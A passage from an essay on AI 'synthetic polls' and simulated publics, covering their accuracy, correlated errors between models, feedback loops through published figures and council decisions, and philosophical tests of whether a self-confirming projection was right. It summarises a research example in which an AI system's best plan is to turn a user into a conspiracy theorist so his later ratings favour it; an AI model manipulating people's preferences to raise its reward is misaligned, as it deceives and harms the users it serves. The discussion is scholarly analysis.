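So some of the near-unanimity among Pew's twins may come from the method rather than from what the model has learned about Americans. Pew Research Center accepts that direct estimates are generally more accurate. Gong and colleagues also found that the errors in direct estimates varied fairly predictably by question and group. A firm could correct these errors before publishing, which would remove much of the systematic push. However, the survey came out before the model's training ended, so the training data may have included some of the results.

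### Would several firms make the same mistake?

50+1, which averages polls and forecasts elections, explains that averaging works because pollsters don't all make the same mistakes. They differ in how they find respondents, word questions and weight answers. If ten projections each have a typical error of 12 points and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 3.8 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is 8.9 points. If every firm uses the same model in the same way, it stays at 12 points, and a reader learns no more from ten firms agreeing than from one firm's projection.

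Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the same 6,700 people, which gives some idea of how far the errors of different models coincide. GPT-5.1 had an average error of 13.3 points and Opus 11.4, but they were accurate on almost entirely different questions. For example, Opus put the share of Americans who are dissatisfied with the state of the country at 70%, one point from the real figure, while GPT-5.1 put it at 100%. Opus was off by 21 points on the question about immigration officers' face coverings, but Pew's *Appendix B* (2026) lists it among the questions that at least one model got within 5 points, so GPT-5.1 must have done much better there.

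On some questions, projections from different models would push opinion in opposite directions. In the human survey, 74% of Republicans had a favourable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Opus estimated 85%, but GPT-5.1 estimated that 63% had an *unfavourable* view. On abortion, 60% of people said that it should be legal in all or most cases. Opus estimated 62%, but GPT-5.1 estimated 48%, a minority.

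A firm that switched from GPT-5.1 to Opus between two projections could therefore report a 14-point rise in support for legal abortion even if nobody had changed their mind. As in the Dutch and Danish experiments, news of the rise might influence readers more than either figure alone. Staying with one product doesn't rule out a false rise, since Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found that the same prompt to ChatGPT gave significantly different results over three months.

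The two models shared some mistakes. Both estimated that nearly every American is worried about petrol prices, but only 68% are. Both overestimated Trump's approval among his own voters, by 13 and 15 points. Neither had any twins who were unsure about sending ground troops to Venezuela, but 17% of the people in Pew's comparison were unsure. Some of these shared mistakes may come from the observations that GPT-5.1 wrote for the profiles.

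Evidence from two models and one survey suggests that AI projections are more alike in exaggerating agreement and certainty than in which side they favour. If this holds more widely, firms using different models would often disagree about which side was ahead, but their projections would all tend to show larger majorities and fewer undecided people than there really are.

### Agreement that isn't there

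An exaggerated majority can hide disagreement even if it moves few opinions. A reader who is told that 98% of Americans think China gets more out of trade can't tell that 24% think both countries benefit equally and 19% aren't sure. If she is in either group, she may decide that her view is too odd to mention. The effect could be worse for people whose answer disappears. On abortion, Opus had the overall balance almost right, and its headline figure would push opinion by only 0.3 points. But it estimated that nobody thinks abortion should be illegal in all cases, when 11% of Americans do.

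The lack of "not sure" answers could have a similar effect. Seeing ordinary polls made Norwegians less likely to choose the middle answer. A synthetic poll also leaves out most undecided people, so a resident with no opinion on the road charge might think she is almost the only one. No experiment has tested how people react to these omissions.

Projections for particular groups raise a further problem, since people may care more about what others like them think. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, the models made groups look too similar or too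 different. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Smith reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups, whereas Verasight's simulated voters understated them.

### Projecting a change of mind

A simulated public that knows too much is a poor guide to what people think now, but it might still resemble a public that had studied the issue, which is what a projected minipublic is supposed to show. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models change their answers as people do. They compared the models with participants in America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters discussed five policy areas. The voters answered the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in moderated groups and hearing competing experts.

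The researchers gave models the voters' demographic profiles and asked them 72 of the questions, with and without the briefing. On five statements about supporters of the other party, such as "They are not thinking clearly", the real voters became less hostile by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. The simulated voters from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by 1.04 to 1.42 points, which Wali and Tayyab describe as five to seven times too far.

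The claim about overshooting depends on a questionable average. Four of the statements are negative, but the fifth is that the other side has good reasons for its views. People agreed with it much more after the event, and the average counts this as increased hostility. With that item reversed, people changed by −0.62 points and Gemini by −1.31, so Gemini moved about twice as far as people, rather than more than six times as far. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction, by +0.53.

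GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions. Its average change was within 0.04 points of people's, although it moved in the opposite direction on 12 of 47 questions. Despite the close average, its simulated voters changed much less individually, with only 8% of their policy answers moving by at least two points, compared with about 48% of people's. Some of the change in people's answers is probably ordinary inconsistency, but a model whose simulated voters barely change their minds can't show who would be persuaded.

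The models were also probably not responding to the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, the simulated voters of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party.

The test was narrower than the event it imitated. The models read a briefing and replied with a single number. They had neither the debate nor the training on real deliberations that Jan Leike proposed, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off. When the researchers added a simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's projected increase in hostility shrank to 0.17 points, but Gemini overshot by even more, so discussion may improve one model's projections and worsen another's.

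If GPT-5.1 were as accurate on the road charge as on these policy questions, it would be wrong about which way a minipublic's opinion shifts about one time in four. Readers would then be told that residents turn against the charge after studying it, when a real group might have come to support it.

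## Can a projection change opinion through the decisions based on it?

Suppose the council in the first road-charge example keeps the 58% projection confidential but introduces the charge because of it. Residents never see the figure, but they can still react to the decision. The charge affects their journeys and spending, and it also gives them cues. For example, they learn that the mayor supports it, or that drivers now pay in their city as well as in others.

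The projection changes opinion in this way only if the council decides differently because of the figure and residents think differently because of the decision. This effect would vary much more from city to city than the effect on newspaper readers. To use invented numbers, suppose the projection makes a charge 10 percentage points more likely, and having a charge raises support by five points. On average, the projection then raises support by half a point, compared with the 1.6 points that publishing a twelve-point overestimate might add. But that average comes from a five-point rise in one city out of ten and no change in the rest.

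### Do reports of public opinion change officials' decisions?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

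Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually are, and can be if they have solid information. This is encouraging if the information is correct, but a legislator who needs a survey to learn what her constituents think would probably also struggle to recognise a wrong figure.

A figure might also influence legislators who hear about it from colleagues, but Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, did not find enough evidence that this indirect exposure changed anyone's behaviour. In a 2014 reanalysis of the experiment, Alexander Coppock had estimated that its total effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for information passing between legislators with similar politics. He revised his conclusion after correcting a coding error that had made all legislators look equally close to one another ideologically.

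Research on government spending suggests that policy also follows opinion over longer periods. Wlezien and Soroka (2012) report in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* that policy and opinion move together on subjects that matter to the public but not on others, and that policy has responded more to changing opinion in the United States than in Britain or Canada. They acknowledge that politicians and the public may both be reacting to something else, such as a greater need for spending. The New Mexico experiment largely rules out that explanation because it used random selection, but it covered only one session of one state's legislature.

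### Do decisions change what people think?

The psychologist Kristin Laurin reported in 2018 that people tend to rationalise a new policy once it takes effect, exaggerating its good side. In her first study, she recruited San Francisco residents through Facebook advertisements and asked about the city's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that 29 people answered the day before the ban began and 50 the following week. The second group was more positive about the ban.

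Her second study questioned smokers in Ontario about a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and her third asked Americans about Donald Trump's presidency. In both, people rationalised more in the days just after the change than in the days just before. People can't have learned much from living with a ban for a few days, so its practical benefits probably don't explain the result. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, is that people feel stuck with a new reality once it has begun.

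The San Francisco study is weak evidence by itself. Different people answered before and after the ban, and those who responded to the first advertisement may already have been more hostile. The groups were also so small that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for a change of attitude within a week. The other two studies make chance a less likely explanation, but Laurin could not randomly assign people to live under each policy.

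People may also react against a restriction. An earlier paper by Laurin and colleagues contrasts research on rationalisation, in which people justify a loss of freedom to themselves, with research that predicts they will react against it. For example, if ice hockey's governing league banned fighting, players who valued fighting might come to accept the ban, or might resent it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applies Laurin's findings to New York's congestion charge and predicts that drivers will eventually view it at least slightly more favourably, however it affects their journeys. It also notes that the effect depends on the person and the issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while attitudes to same-sex marriage shifted less after the court legalised it.

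A politician's position can influence people even before any policy changes. *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* reports a field experiment by Broockman and Butler in which state legislators sent some constituents a letter taking the opposite side from them on an issue. Those constituents moved significantly towards the legislator's position, compared with constituents who received no letter. A mayor who backed a road charge because of a projection might therefore persuade some residents simply by announcing her view.

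A law can have a similar effect without enforcement. In *Aspirational Laws in Action*, a randomised field experiment on an unenforced public smoking ban, Depoorter and Tontrup found that such a law can make people more sensitive to others breaking it, whatever they think of the law and even if the smoke does them no material harm.

An AI system could also act on a projection without involving an official. Under Jan Leike's proposal, a simulated minipublic could determine how a chatbot answers a contested question. Most users would see the answer but not the debate behind it. Since conversations with language models can change people's political views, the minipublic's verdict could influence many users who don't know it exists.

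### How an accurate projection can defeat itself

On many issues, people want less of a policy as they get more of it. Wlezien and Soroka call this the thermostatic model, because the public acts like a thermostat and the government like a heating system. In their notation:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is how much more or less policy the public wants. If P rises and P* stays the same, R falls.

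Suppose a city charges drivers £4, and residents' preferred charges are spread evenly between £0 and £10, so 60% want a higher charge. A firm projects this correctly, and the council raises the charge to £7. Now only 30% want a higher charge. Compared with a new survey, the projection looks twice as high as it should have been, although no resident's preferred charge has changed.

The result depends on which question people are asked. Whether the charge should be higher is a question about R, which falls when the charge rises. Whether people approve of the charge is closer to what Laurin studied, and approval may rise after the charge takes effect. A resident could get used to paying £7 and still object to £8. The same decision could therefore make a projection of general approval come true and a projection of demand for a higher charge turn out wrong.

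Thermostatic reactions can correct a council that has gone too far, but only if the council finds out about them. In the same city, the average preferred charge is £5. If the firm always overestimates this by £2 and the council sets the charge at the projected £7, residents will want it to be £2 lower on average. An ordinary survey would reveal this, but the firm will still project £7, so a council that relies on it will think the charge is exactly right.

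If residents also adapt to the charge, the error can spread into their opinions. Suppose their average preference moves a quarter of the way from its original level towards what they pay. It rises from £5 to £5.50, the firm projects £7.50, and the council raises the charge again. If k is the share of the gap that residents close and e is the firm's error, the average preference eventually rises by:

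k × e ÷ (1 − k) = 0.25 × £2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ £0.67

The charge settles at about £7.67, while residents want about £5.67. The formula is the same as the one for a repeated error in published figures, with k in place of the response slope. Here, though, residents have moved towards the projection without seeing it.

The figure of a quarter is invented, and the strength of the thermostatic reaction varies. Wlezien and Soroka found evidence for the model in 17 countries, but they expect the public to react less where several levels of government share responsibility, because it is harder to tell what each is doing. On subjects that get very little attention, the public may not react at all. They explain in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that news coverage gives people a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a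 whole responds, not just its best-informed members.

*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* limits the thermostatic model to partisan issues, although these include most of the questions pollsters ask. It uses a different model for cultural change, where opinion follows long-term trends. On the unfamiliar questions where projections are most tempting, a public reaction is therefore least likely to alert a council to its mistake.

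### Who uses simulated publics?

eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims that governments are increasingly turning to AI to anticipate how communities might respond to policies, but it doesn't name one that has. Its main example is a method for testing such simulations. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gives a model a group's demographic details and earlier answers, has it predict the spread of the group's answers to a new question, and compares this with the real answers.

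Singapore provides a documented case of government use, though for a narrower purpose. In September 2026, GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* described Echo, a tool that lets public officers test a message on AI personas before releasing it. Echo is meant to check whether citizens will understand the message, not whether they support the policy. The agency wants to avoid mistakes like a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021 that showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children while a man relaxed on a sofa. Many people took it as a message about gender roles.

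Singapore has other ways to hear from the public. Pereira and Xing, in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, mention a national exercise that reached more than 200,000 people through surveys, partnerships and other activities. They think simulations could help policymakers test ideas early, but worry that organisations will be tempted to hold fewer interviews. If that happened, officials would have fewer chances to notice an error in a simulation.

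The evidence about campaigns comes mainly from companies selling the technology. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) quotes Aaru's boast that its technology is "used to select candidates for office", but we can't tell from this how much a simulation influenced any selection. Jon Nash, co-founder of the research company Prime Radiant, told Key that the company was still developing tools for a British mayoral election. Canvassers could ask which topics to raise and get suggestions for each street. If they followed the suggestions, residents of one street would hear more about parking, and residents of the next more about air pollution, because of what a model predicted about them.

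Heartland Forward's use of Aaru is better documented, but there is still no evidence that a legislator voted differently because of the simulation.

Decision-makers may also act on AI answers without knowing it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Mother Jones that at least 4% of responses in his recent experiment on a major survey platform were not from humans. If 4% of the responses to a poll came from AI and all of them supported a road charge, 48% support among the human respondents would be reported as just over 50%.

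### When may a party rely on a simulated focus group?

In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for political parties that want to replace some of their focus groups with simulations. A party first has to decide what the group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, the rules require a human group, however little is at stake. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. AI may still help to plan and analyse the discussion.

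If the party only wants to compare messages or test its strategy, the rules depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| Risk | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Shortening a list of slogans | Characters played by a language model, or simulations based on data about voters |
| Real but fairly reversible decisions | Scheduling or allocating resources | Simulations based on data about voters, adjusted after a quick check with real people |
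| High stakes | Paid advertising or targeting voters | Simulations checked with real people, followed by human focus groups or experiments before the party acts |

The rules for the middle level of risk are unclear. In an invented example, a party uses a simulation to compare three messages and then decides which to invest in. Novelli and colleagues say that simulations based only on voter data are no longer enough for that decision, and they have the party hold three human focus groups. But they allow such simulations again when the party later tests how its chosen message would withstand attack, which carries the same level of risk. They do not test whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions.

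A faction could commission simulations until one supports its position, and accuracy tests would miss this. Suppose supporters of a road charge run ten simulations, each with a typical error of 12 points, and the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. The most favourable result would overestimate support by about 18 points on average, even though the simulations were unbiased as a group. Novelli and colleagues recommend that different people commission and interpret a simulation, and that outsiders audit it when the stakes are high. They also worry that parties that rely on simulations for several elections will lose the skill of listening to voters.

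Even a party that follows all these rules could contribute to the feedback loop, because the people in its human focus groups may already have heard messages that it or its rivals chose with simulations. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a similar concern. She fears that political leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and reflect the answer back to the public, creating a reality with "artificiality" at its core.

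So far, tests of AI projections have mostly measured their accuracy, as in the Pew trial that Smith describes. The New Mexico legislators received answers from real constituents, and the studies of bans and legislators' letters did not involve projections. To test whether projections change decisions and those decisions then change opinion, researchers could give some city councils a survey of their residents, some a labelled AI projection and others neither, then measure how each council votes and what residents think a year later. They would need many councils facing the same choice, because each city provides only one decision.

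## If people come to agree with a projection, was it right?

Suppose that a city will hold a referendum on a road charge in a month. Without any projection, 49% of residents would vote for the charge, and residents correctly believe that 49% would. A firm then runs a synthetic poll and announces that the public wants the charge, with 60% in favour. Every resident reads this. With a response slope of 0.135, support becomes:

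49 + 0.135 × (60 − 49) ≈ 50.5%

The charge passes. The firm concludes that its projection was right, because it said the public would want the charge and the public now wants it.

But the charge would have lost if the firm had published nothing. The projection was wrong about the residents it described, and publishing it created a majority that matched the headline. The percentage was never accurate, but 50.5% and 60% are both majorities, so a client who cares only about which side wins will think the projection was correct.

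A more accurate figure could have hurt the firm's reputation. A projection of 56% would have been closer than 60% to what residents thought beforehand, but if the firm had published it, support would have reached only 49.9% and the charge would have failed.

Later agreement is evidence that a projection was right only if a correct projection was more likely than a wrong one to produce that agreement. If support would have been 51% without the projection, publishing a figure of 60% would have raised it to 52.2%. The charge passes in both cases, so nobody can tell from the result whether a majority supported it before the firm said one did.

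With a slope this low, the problem arises only in close contests. Publishing 60% can turn a minority into a majority only if support among people who haven't seen the projection is above about 48.4%. With the slope of 0.31 that may suit unfamiliar questions, the threshold falls to 45.5%. With a slope of 1, any figure the firm published would come true. The preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a study of how desires adjust to circumstances, describes a similar extreme in which people's desires adapt without limit. Any policy would then satisfy them, so a government couldn't choose between policies by asking which would satisfy people's desires.

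### Compared with what?

Arbital gives an example of acting on what someone would want. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring him that because you think he would have asked for it if he had known. To check your judgement, you would need to know what he would have chosen if he had looked in the refrigerator himself. If he drinks the lemonade you hand him, that is weaker evidence that you were right.

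For the road charge, one could compare a claim about what residents would want with their opinion when they had not seen the projection, their opinion after a discussion in which nobody had seen it, or their opinion after a discussion in which everybody had. The referendum measured none of these, because voters had seen the projection but had not taken part in an organised discussion.

The comparisons can give different answers. In the invented cases below, the firm claims that a majority would want the charge.

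| What happens in the city | Unexposed support | Support after discussion without the projection | Support after discussion with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents warm to the charge as they learn more | 49% | 57% | 58% |
| The projection tips the discussion | 49% | 46% | 52% |
| Residents like the charge until they study it | 54% | 45% | 46% |
| Residents resent an AI predicting their verdict | 49% | 57% | 48% |

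If residents come to support the charge as they learn more about it, an ordinary survey would contradict the firm, but the firm would be right about what people want once they know more. If the projection itself sways the discussion, a minipublic that met after publication would appear to confirm a claim that is false by both of the other comparisons. Deliberation alone therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the members of a new minipublic will probably have read the projection if the local newspaper has already printed it.

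The right comparison depends on what the firm claimed. If the claim was about what residents think now, the projection should be compared with the opinions of residents who haven't seen it. If the claim was about what they would think after studying the charge, it should be compared with the opinions of residents who have discussed the charge without seeing the projection. Using residents who saw the projection before their discussion tests a stranger claim, that people would accept the charge after hearing that they would accept it. A council might still want to know this, since it has to govern people who have read about the projection in the newspaper.

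*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the more general problem of what an AI system should aim for when it can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In the paper, a system influences someone's preferences if those preferences would have developed differently had the system done nothing.

In this comparison, preferences keep changing even when the AI does nothing, so a survey taken before publication is only an approximate baseline. If a new bus route would have raised support for the charge from 49% to 51% by referendum day anyway, the firm was right that a majority would vote for it, even though the earlier survey found only a minority in favor.

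An example from Carroll and colleagues has the same structure as the failed inference. A system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which he at first rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates more of them at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. Over three or more steps, its best plan is to convert him, and afterwards Bob will agree that it gives him what he wants.

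Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding whose preferences count when preferences change. Five of them apply fairly directly to the road charge.

| Preferences the AI should satisfy | Meaning for the road charge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have at the end | Support after publication | It rewards the AI for changing people's minds by any means |
| Those people had at the start | Support before publication | It ignores good reasons for changing one's mind later |
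| Those people would have had without the AI | Unexposed opinion as it develops over time | It gives up improvements that the AI could have helped people make |
| One set that the designers consider correct | For example, what fully informed residents would want, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set people might come to have | The council acts only if residents would be at least as well off by their exposed and their unexposed preferences | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

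They conclude that all eight standards either allow influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Their model describes one person and one system, but they think it could be adapted to the combined preferences of a group. They also point out that Bob's story could be retold, with the same numbers, so that the influence seems desirable. A good teacher, for example, might lead a student to value something he once disliked. Telling the cases apart requires looking at how the change came about, and there are at least three ways to do this.

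### Opinion the projection did not cause

The strictest view is that a projection is right only if it matches an opinion that it did not cause. People normally expect a report to describe something that would be true without it. If a projection's own effects can help make it right, its publisher gains power over the outcome that no resident agreed to give. In the invented city with two stable self-confirming figures, at most one can match what residents would think without seeing a projection, so critics can use this view to object if a firm publishes whichever figure it prefers.

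Elster's work supports this position. In the fable that gives his book its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by his own account he loses nothing if someone excludes him from them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would be excluded, so it is hard to justify the exclusion by appealing to his preferences.

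A resident who reads that 60% support the road charge may decide that it is bound to come and start to like the idea. If the council then cites her support to justify the charge, it makes the same mistake, since she supports it only because she expects the council to introduce it. But the comparison doesn't apply to a resident who changes her mind because the projection led her to learn something about traffic.

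The problem with this position is that unexposed opinion has causes too. The philosopher John Christman observes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that nobody is self-made, and that many influences explain the values we have. Some of those influences are mistakes. In the invented city where residents underestimated support for the charge, that mistake was part of the reason unexposed support was low. It would be odd to treat the earlier opinion as more authentic just because no AI had affected it. Residents who have never had a reliable bus may also, like the fox, have stopped wanting one long before anyone ran a simulation.

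Holding people to their earlier preferences can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a council that acted only on opinion unexposed to the projection could impose a decision that most residents no longer wanted.

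### Opinions people stand by

On a more permissive view, an opinion that a projection caused is acceptable if the people who hold it endorse it on reflection, knowing where it came from. Defenders of this view can say that every opinion has causes, so it makes little sense to disqualify one because an AI was among them. Donald Bruckner argues along these lines in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). He thinks many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and he uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to judge whether it is rational.

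Christman asks about the history of a desire as well as the person's present attitude to it. As Mele (1993) quotes them in *History and Personal Autonomy*, his conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire are roughly these:

- She did not resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
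- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A resident who applies the first condition to her support for the road charge would have to ask whether she would have let the 60% figure influence her if she had known at the time that the firm had interviewed nobody. If she would have ignored the figure, her support fails the condition, even if she is now pleased with the charge.

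A test that looks only at present attitudes can give the opposite answer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, proposed asking whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes a man who is firmly against adopting a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. He comes to love the child, and when the government reveals its methods, he says he is glad it used them. The government passes the test, although it seems to have violated his autonomy. It would probably fail Christman's conditions, because the man would have resisted if he had noticed what was happening.

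Pettigrew also asks when the endorsement must happen. If it must happen while a person has the desire, an addict who endorses his craving counts as autonomous. If it must happen earlier, few people who become parents count as autonomous, because many did not share a parent's values beforehand.

One way to avoid choosing between the two moments is to combine them. Pettigrew, who wrote a book on such choices, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and gives each some weight. If a resident would have rated the road charge at −4 before reading the projection and rates it at +6 afterwards, equal weights give an average of +1, in favour. Giving her earlier self 70% of the weight makes it −1, against. The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew acknowledges that how to set them is an open question. The later self also exists only if the firm publishes the projection,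 so counting her lets the firm help to choose which selves are in the group.

People might also endorse whichever of several opinions they came to hold. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates nudges that help people get what they already want, or overcome a lack of self-control, from nudges that create the preference by which people later judge them. In the last case, the test may not give a single answer. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about life-changing decisions, where people might be happy either way. If residents of the city with two self-confirming figures would stand by their opinions at both 30% and 70%, their endorsement can't show which figure the firm should have published.

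In the referendum example, support rose by 1.5 points, or 15 residents in every 1,000, but neither the council nor the residents can identify those 15. A resident knows that she supports the charge now, but not what she would have thought without reading the newspaper. The council could tell everyone how the firm produced its figure and that support was 49% without exposure to it, then survey them again. If support fell back to 49%, the increase had probably depended on people not knowing this. If it stayed at 50.5%, residents might have accepted the influence on reflection, found new reasons for their opinion, or disliked admitting that a newspaper had misled them.

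Even sincere endorsement may not show that a projection was right. Christman discusses the idea that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from. He objects that severe conditioning could also produce this identification. A single newspaper story is not severe conditioning, but if people spent years with AI systems that told them what they and their neighbours would want, those systems could partly shape both their opinions and how they reflect on them.

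### Reasons and headcounts

Under the third position, the answer depends on why people changed their minds. Suppose two residents start to support the charge after reading the same article. The first learns from it that the charge would pay for a bus route past the hospital, and she confirms this in the council's budget. The second supports the charge because she read that 60% of residents do. If the newspaper retracts the percentage, only the first resident still has a reason for her opinion.

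The case for this position is that people can examine, repeat and refute an argument, whoever first made it, so it doesn't matter that the AI led the first resident to her argument. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly distinguishes arguments from a false headcount, which gives people no new facts, arguments or self-knowledge.

The position also fits one side of an old disagreement about politics. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes a view that politics aims at the best compromise between people's existing private interests, with the secret vote as the decisive act. On that view, any change in those interests during the process is hard to evaluate. He contrasts it with views on which political behaviour is not essentially private. If citizens engage in politics in front of each other, they can reasonably expect to change each other's minds, and how they do it becomes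 important.

But people don't always know what influenced them. In an example Ben Colburn takes from fellow philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. A member of the audience then buys one and sincerely explains that she likes ice cream. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) calls an influence covert if it could not explain a person's preference once she was aware of it. He thinks this covertness makes adaptive preferences bad for autonomy. For example, the fox in the fable says that the grapes are sour, and he could not sincerely say that he dislikes them because he can't reach them.

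Unconscious influence doesn't by itself threaten autonomy. Colburn points out that people usually become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous. A resident therefore doesn't need to trace the origin of all her opinions. Colburn's test is whether the projection could still have influenced her if she had known how it was doing so. She might comfortably say, "So many of my neighbours support the charge that there must be something in it." She would find it harder to say, "I think the charge is fair because I don't want to be the odd one out." By this test, conforming to her neighbours would threaten her autonomy more than learning from them, even if her opinion changed by the same amount.

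One objection is that a majority's opinion can itself be a reason to change one's mind. A resident may have decided, after thinking about it, to go along with the majority on local matters. Christman says that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices made that way. But this resident wants to follow the actual majority, and the firm told her about a majority that did not exist.

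The second objection is that bad arguments can mislead people as much as a false percentage can. A language model can supply any number of plausible arguments for one side, and a resident who ignores the percentage but reads only those arguments may end up no better informed. So besides asking whether reasons changed her mind, someone has to check whether those reasons are true and whether she heard the arguments against them.

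The strictest of the three positions best answers whether the projection was right. The firm claimed that a majority wanted the charge, but without its announcement there would have been no majority. Endorsement and good reasons cannot make that claim true in retrospect. They do matter when the council decides how much weight to give residents' current opinion. If the 15 residents in every 1,000 had checked the traffic figures and found them convincing, the council would have no good reason to discount their support, even though the projection that prompted it was wrong. Elected representatives also change the opinions they answer to, and theories of representation disagree about whether this is a fault.

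### Counting the same views twice

A defender of the firm could reply that other people's views are good evidence, so a resident who moves towards the reported majority is taking account of what her neighbours know. The new majority would then be better informed than the old minority. But that depends on where the projection came from, even on a factual question such as whether the charge will reduce traffic.

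Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that the charge will or won't reduce traffic. Her neighbours judge the question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Each opinion should then multiply the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, towards whichever answer the neighbour gives. She talks to ten neighbours, and six say that traffic will fall while four say that it won't. The opposing opinions cancel out, leaving two in favour:

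odds = 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%

A firm then trains a model on posts by the same ten neighbours and publishes a projection that 60% of residents expect traffic to fall. If she treats this as the opinions of ten more people, she calculates:

odds = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1, or a probability of 84%

She is now much more confident but has learned nothing new, because she has counted the same ten people twice. The number of simulated respondents makes this mistake easier to make. If the firm says it simulated 5,000 residents and she treats them all as independent, she will be practically certain, although the projection still rests on ten people's posts. Real models learn from far more text, but much of it also repeats what other people have said. The studies that Oktar and Lombrozo review showed that people are bad at noticing such repetition.

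If she had never spoken to her neighbours, the projection would be new evidence to her. If it also represented their views correctly, she would be right to move from 50% to 69%. The double counting would then happen in the city as a whole, because her neighbours' views would count once through their own votes and again through their influence on hers.

When people adopt a projection instead of judging for themselves, a large majority can be less reliable than a small one. If 101 residents each judge the traffic question independently, with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If an AI instead accurately reports the majority view of eleven earlier respondents and all 101 residents adopt it, they will be unanimous but right about 75% of the time, because their agreement reflects only eleven independent judgements.

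A projection could add evidence about traffic if the model had also learned how similar charges worked in other cities. But the firm could publish that evidence directly, and residents could then judge how similar those cities were to their own. They can't do that if they see only a percentage.

In the referendum example, the deciding 1.5 points came from residents who trusted a figure that was eleven points too high. Their votes were as valid as anyone's, but if they changed their minds only because of that figure, their votes reflected no further knowledge of the charge. If the firm then uses the 50.5% as data for its next projection, it will be asking others to trust the judgement of a group that includes these residents.

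## Is shaping opinion a flaw, or what every representative does?

Politicians also announce what the public wants, and the public sometimes comes to want it. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), a podcast interview, the political scientist Lisa Disch gives the example of lead in petrol. She says Americans in the 1970s did not start out thinking about it. Other people considered the problem for them and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. A survey before the campaign might have found little demand for unleaded fuel, but few people would now call the campaign a failure of democracy.

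A firm that overestimates support for a road charge could defend itself in the same way. It could argue that public opinion isn't fully formed until someone claims to speak for it, so everyone who does so helps to form it. By that argument, the firm is doing what mayors, campaigners and pollsters have always done.

### Speaking for a public that has not yet formed

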